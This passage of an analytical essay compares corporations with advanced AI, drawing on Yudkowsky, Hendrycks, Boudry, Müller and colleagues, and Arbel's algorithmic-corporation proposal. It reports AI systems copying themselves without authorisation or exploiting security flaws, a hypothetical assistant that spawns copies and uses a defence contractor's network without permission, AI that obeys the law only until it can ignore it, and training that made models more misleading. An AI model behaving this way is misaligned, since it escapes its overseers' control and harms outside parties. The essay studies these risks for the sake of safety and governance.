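Employees have often failed to object when the victims were strangers. Coen's men carried out the conquest of the Banda Islands, and DuPont's executives kept using PFOA even though the company's medical and legal departments wanted to stop. Yudkowsky's point is strongest for a disaster that would also kill the employees and much weaker for ordinary harm to outsiders.

Yudkowsky also argues that companies are often no cleverer than the people in them. If a company the size of Microsoft had entered a Go match in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its strongest player, and would have lost to the world champion. Boeing's engineers can together design a far better airliner than any one of them could, but he thinks corporate strategy is more like Go, and that firms are "usually strategically dumber than their smartest employee".

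A company is limited by how fast its employees can think, and it grows by hiring more people, who then have to explain things to each other. An advanced AI might run much faster than a human brain, copy itself and improve its own algorithms. Companies also face governments and other companies as quick and clever as they are, whereas nobody could keep up with an AI that had a large enough lead.

### Firms without employees

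The restraint that employees provide may not last. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that companies and governments have served people fairly well mainly because they need people. Voters and customers influence these institutions deliberately. Workers, taxpayers and soldiers also have influence because they are hard to replace. For example, workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

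AI could make the people that firms and governments rely on easier to replace. A firm that keeps close human control over its decisions may be slower and more expensive than one that hands them to AI, so competition would push firms to remove people from those decisions. The firms could then spend their profits on lobbying for more automation. A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as in some states that depend on oil revenue. All this could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions.

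The argument is a forecast, and the law can slow the process. Delaware, for example, requires company directors to be human. But directors would be a weak check if they couldn't follow their AI managers' decisions or couldn't afford to overrule them. Competition and monopoly both carry risks. A monopolist could afford to keep people it didn't need, but if it replaced them, customers who objected would have nowhere else to go.

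### Copying, speed and strategy in late 2026

By late 2026 AI systems had some of the advantages on Yudkowsky's list. Developers can run as many copies of a model as they have computing power for, whereas a company has to train each new employee. Arbel and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, a model that can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a single task. Early in the year, they wrote that AI systems could complete software tasks that take an expert nearly five hours. By December, the leading models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI also does a growing share of the research behind new AI systems.

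Other advantages had not appeared. Yudkowsky imagined copies that cooperate perfectly, but one of the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face attack refused to take part. AI systems were still poor at running businesses. In Andon Labs' vending simulation, one of the best models earned about a quarter of what a good human strategy would. No AI system had enough of a lead to ignore other developers or governments.

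### What the law asks of directors

Another objection is that companies do not simply maximise profit, and the law does not require them to. In Burwell v. Hobby Lobby (2014), the US Supreme Court wrote that corporate law does not require companies to pursue profit at the expense of everything else. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, but also to consider employees, the community and the environment. Directors of a Delaware company may not knowingly break the law, even if they expect the profits to exceed the fines.

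This leaves managers a good deal of freedom, though less when rivals threaten to put the firm out of business. Some use it to treat waste that they could have dumped. Others use it for their own benefit, as the East India Company's employees did. Yudkowsky notes that companies sometimes act as if they wanted to survive, and sometimes as if their executives were lazy.

A paperclip maximiser would have no such freedom, but today's AI systems are not much like one. Arbel and colleagues describe an AI agent's goals as a rough generalisation from its training data, the rewards it received, its developer's and user's instructions, and its surroundings. These influences often conflict. Developers also reward models for solving long problems with checkable answers, which seems to make the models both able and inclined to keep pursuing a goal. An AI agent with mixed and partly accidental goals is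 more like a real company than a paperclip maximiser.

A clearer difference is that outsiders can more easily discover what went wrong in a corporation than in an AI model. A court could read DuPont's memos about PFOA. Anyone with access to an AI model can inspect the billions of numbers that make it up, but people understand very little of what those numbers mean.

### Breeding and survival

Markets select companies by letting some fail, while developers train AI systems and choose which to release. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will shape AI systems anyway. Natural selection requires only that systems differ, that later systems inherit some of their traits, and that those traits affect how widely a system spreads. Hendrycks expects some companies to tell their agents never to break the law, and less responsible companies to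 tell theirs only to avoid getting caught. Agents with weaker constraints have more options, so they will usually perform better and spread.

Suppose two agents each earn £100 a task, but one of them breaks a law once in every 100 tasks to earn an extra £500. That agent averages £105 a task, so a firm that looks only at earnings will choose it. If the firm has a one in ten chance of paying a £10,000 fine for each offence, the average drops to £95 and the firm will choose the law-abiding agent.

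Hendrycks also imagines a happier outcome, in which one laboratory dominates AI as Google dominates search, and sells its system cheaply enough to discourage rivals. The monopoly protects people here, but only because the laboratory's researchers are trustworthy and careful. He thinks this outcome is highly improbable.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding meets the same three conditions. Breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing, so many breeds have become meek and obedient. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop, copy and withdraw, and can select against selfishness. Boudry and Friederich accept that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army could breed AI to kill, as some people breed fighting dogs. They also accept that Hendrycks could be right if AI systems went "feral", copying themselves without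 supervision and competing for resources. Their reply doesn't cover instrumental convergence, which could lead an AI to seek power without any natural selection.

They also point out that air travel became safer despite intense competition, because passengers care about safety. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures that helped to bankrupt the airline Pan Am. But airline passengers are customers who are themselves at risk in a crash, while an AI agent can harm people who never agreed to use it. The field studies suggest that competition does much less for people who don't choose the supplier.

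Nuclear power is a better example for Boudry and Friederich's argument, because an accident can harm neighbours who had no say in the risk. It too became safer, but its regulators could concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a general-purpose AI could go wrong in many more ways, which makes it harder to regulate.

### The 2026 debate over AI that can evolve

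In April 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, drew a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*. In "breeder" scenarios people control which systems reproduce, and in "ecosystem" scenarios AI systems spread in an open environment and people lose control. They report that selfish replication in open environments reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. They think current research is moving AI towards such conditions.

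In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents produce new versions of themselves by rewriting their own code. Boudry argued in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people still set the coding tests that largely decide which agents reproduce.

Müller and colleagues also argued that farmers breed animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which narrows the gap in intelligence that lets people control it. Boudry answered that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it has little opportunity to escape control.

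They also disagreed about models that anyone can download and modify. Müller and colleagues argued that even if a developer selects for obedience, online platforms may later select for engagement, and criminals for skill at attacking computers. Boudry replied that the platforms and criminals are still breeders. He compared the possible harm with that of cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. Cigarettes have no drive for power, but the companies that sold them did enormous damage. His reply therefore leaves open the possibility that fully domesticated AI could do similar harm to increase a company's profit.

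In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) object that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing the failure. They also cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They accept that this ability did not evolve, but think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

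In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry pointed out that farmers bred animals for thousands of years without knowing about genes. He also argued that current language models don't deceive in the biological sense, because a model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. El and Zou's experiment is a partial counterexample, because training models to win over an audience made misleading messages more common in most cases.

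Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. To make such rules workable, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for measurable thresholds for when an AI system is evolvable enough to need special controls.

Boudry's argument also depends on how much freedom the breeders have. Most leading AI developers are companies, so market selection acts on them too. If customers prefer a more capable agent to a more cautious one, a developer that breeds for caution may lose business to one that doesn't. Competition between firms can therefore influence which traits developers select for, even if no AI system reproduces by itself.

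### Applying company law to AI

Governments restrain companies with several measures that would be hard to use against an AI system.

| Measure | Why it can work on a company | Nearest equivalent for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking the charter | A company needs legal existence to own property and trade | Shutting the system down and deleting it | Copies may survive elsewhere |
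| Fines | Owners and managers want to keep the money | Taking an AI agent's assets | AI agents cannot legally own any |
| Personal liability | Directors fear prison and financial ruin | Suing or prosecuting developers and users | They may have had no practical way to prevent the harm |
| Break-up | Separately owned firms have reason to compete | Splitting up the developer, or requiring differently trained models | Copies of one model may share the same goals |

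These measures have a mixed record even with companies. Parliament took 85 years to replace the East India Company's government of India, and DuPont decided not to install an incinerator 33 years before it settled claims over PFOA for about $670 million.

With AI, a court may be unable to tell which agent did the damage. Arbel and colleagues imagine a woman who lets an AI assistant speed up her home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents built by other companies, and together they use a defence contractor's network without permission. When investigators arrive three months later, some of the agents no longer exist. Punishing the woman would do little good, because she had no practical way to prevent the intrusion.

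Punishing the wrong AI agent would be equally useless. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, Betty has no reason to behave. If the twins share all their goals, a court must punish both, or one will take the blame while the other carries on.

The algorithmic corporation that Arbel and colleagues propose avoids the need to count agents. A public registry would record the corporation's human owners and the permissions of the AI agents that act for it. Its AI manager could let one agent spend up to $100 and another only read network settings, and anyone dealing with them could check these limits in the registry. Courts would treat anything the agents did with the corporation's credentials as the corporation's own act. The manager would have good reason to trust only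 agents that share its goals, since a bad choice could lose the corporation money and computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect that the law will eventually have to make registration compulsory for AI agents that deal with the public.

The threat of losing its assets is meant to keep a corporation within the law. That threat won't work on an agent that has no lasting goals or can get what it needs illegally.

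The threat of losing assets is a weak deterrent against very large harms. Suppose an algorithmic corporation owns £50,000 and has a 50% chance of getting caught. Its expected loss is at most £25,000, so an illegal act worth £40,000 is still profitable on average, even if it does £2 million of damage. Limited liability creates the same problem in ordinary companies, but their directors can also go to prison. Arbel and colleagues would give the human owners limited liability at first, and are open to tightening the rules if that proves too lenient.

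An AI might also obey the law until it was powerful enough to ignore it. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts could seize the assets of a misbehaving corporation and dissolve it, and that other algorithmic corporations would help stop it because they profit from a stable legal order. Their help would work only if most of them were law-abiding. In Chassang's model, for example, strict enforcement among AI agents fails once selfish agents make up a third of the population.

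The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, by contrast, wants to ban businesses run by algorithms, which he expects to be useful mainly for crime. Others might worry that successful algorithmic corporations would come to own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that someone will receive the profits from automation in any case, and that voters could tax these corporations and share out the money. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, a government that depended on those taxes would have less reason to do what voters wanted.

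### Two misuses of the comparison

Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that AI could be worse than corporations, because a precedent for one kind of agent doesn't make a more capable kind harmless. He is responding to people who conclude that AI can be no worse than corporations, which humanity has survived. Companies have needed human workers and moved at human speed, which gave other people time to respond. Even so, the Dutch East India Company destroyed the society of the Banda Islands.

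Others conclude, as Chiang nearly did, that corporations are the only real danger. Yudkowsky objects that they would first have to show that superintelligent AI is harmless or sufficiently unlikely, which they can't do by listing corporate crimes. The two dangers are also connected, because companies build most of the leading AI systems. A developer that dismissed a safety warning, as DuPont did with PFOA, could release an AI that caused harm the company's own shareholders never wanted.
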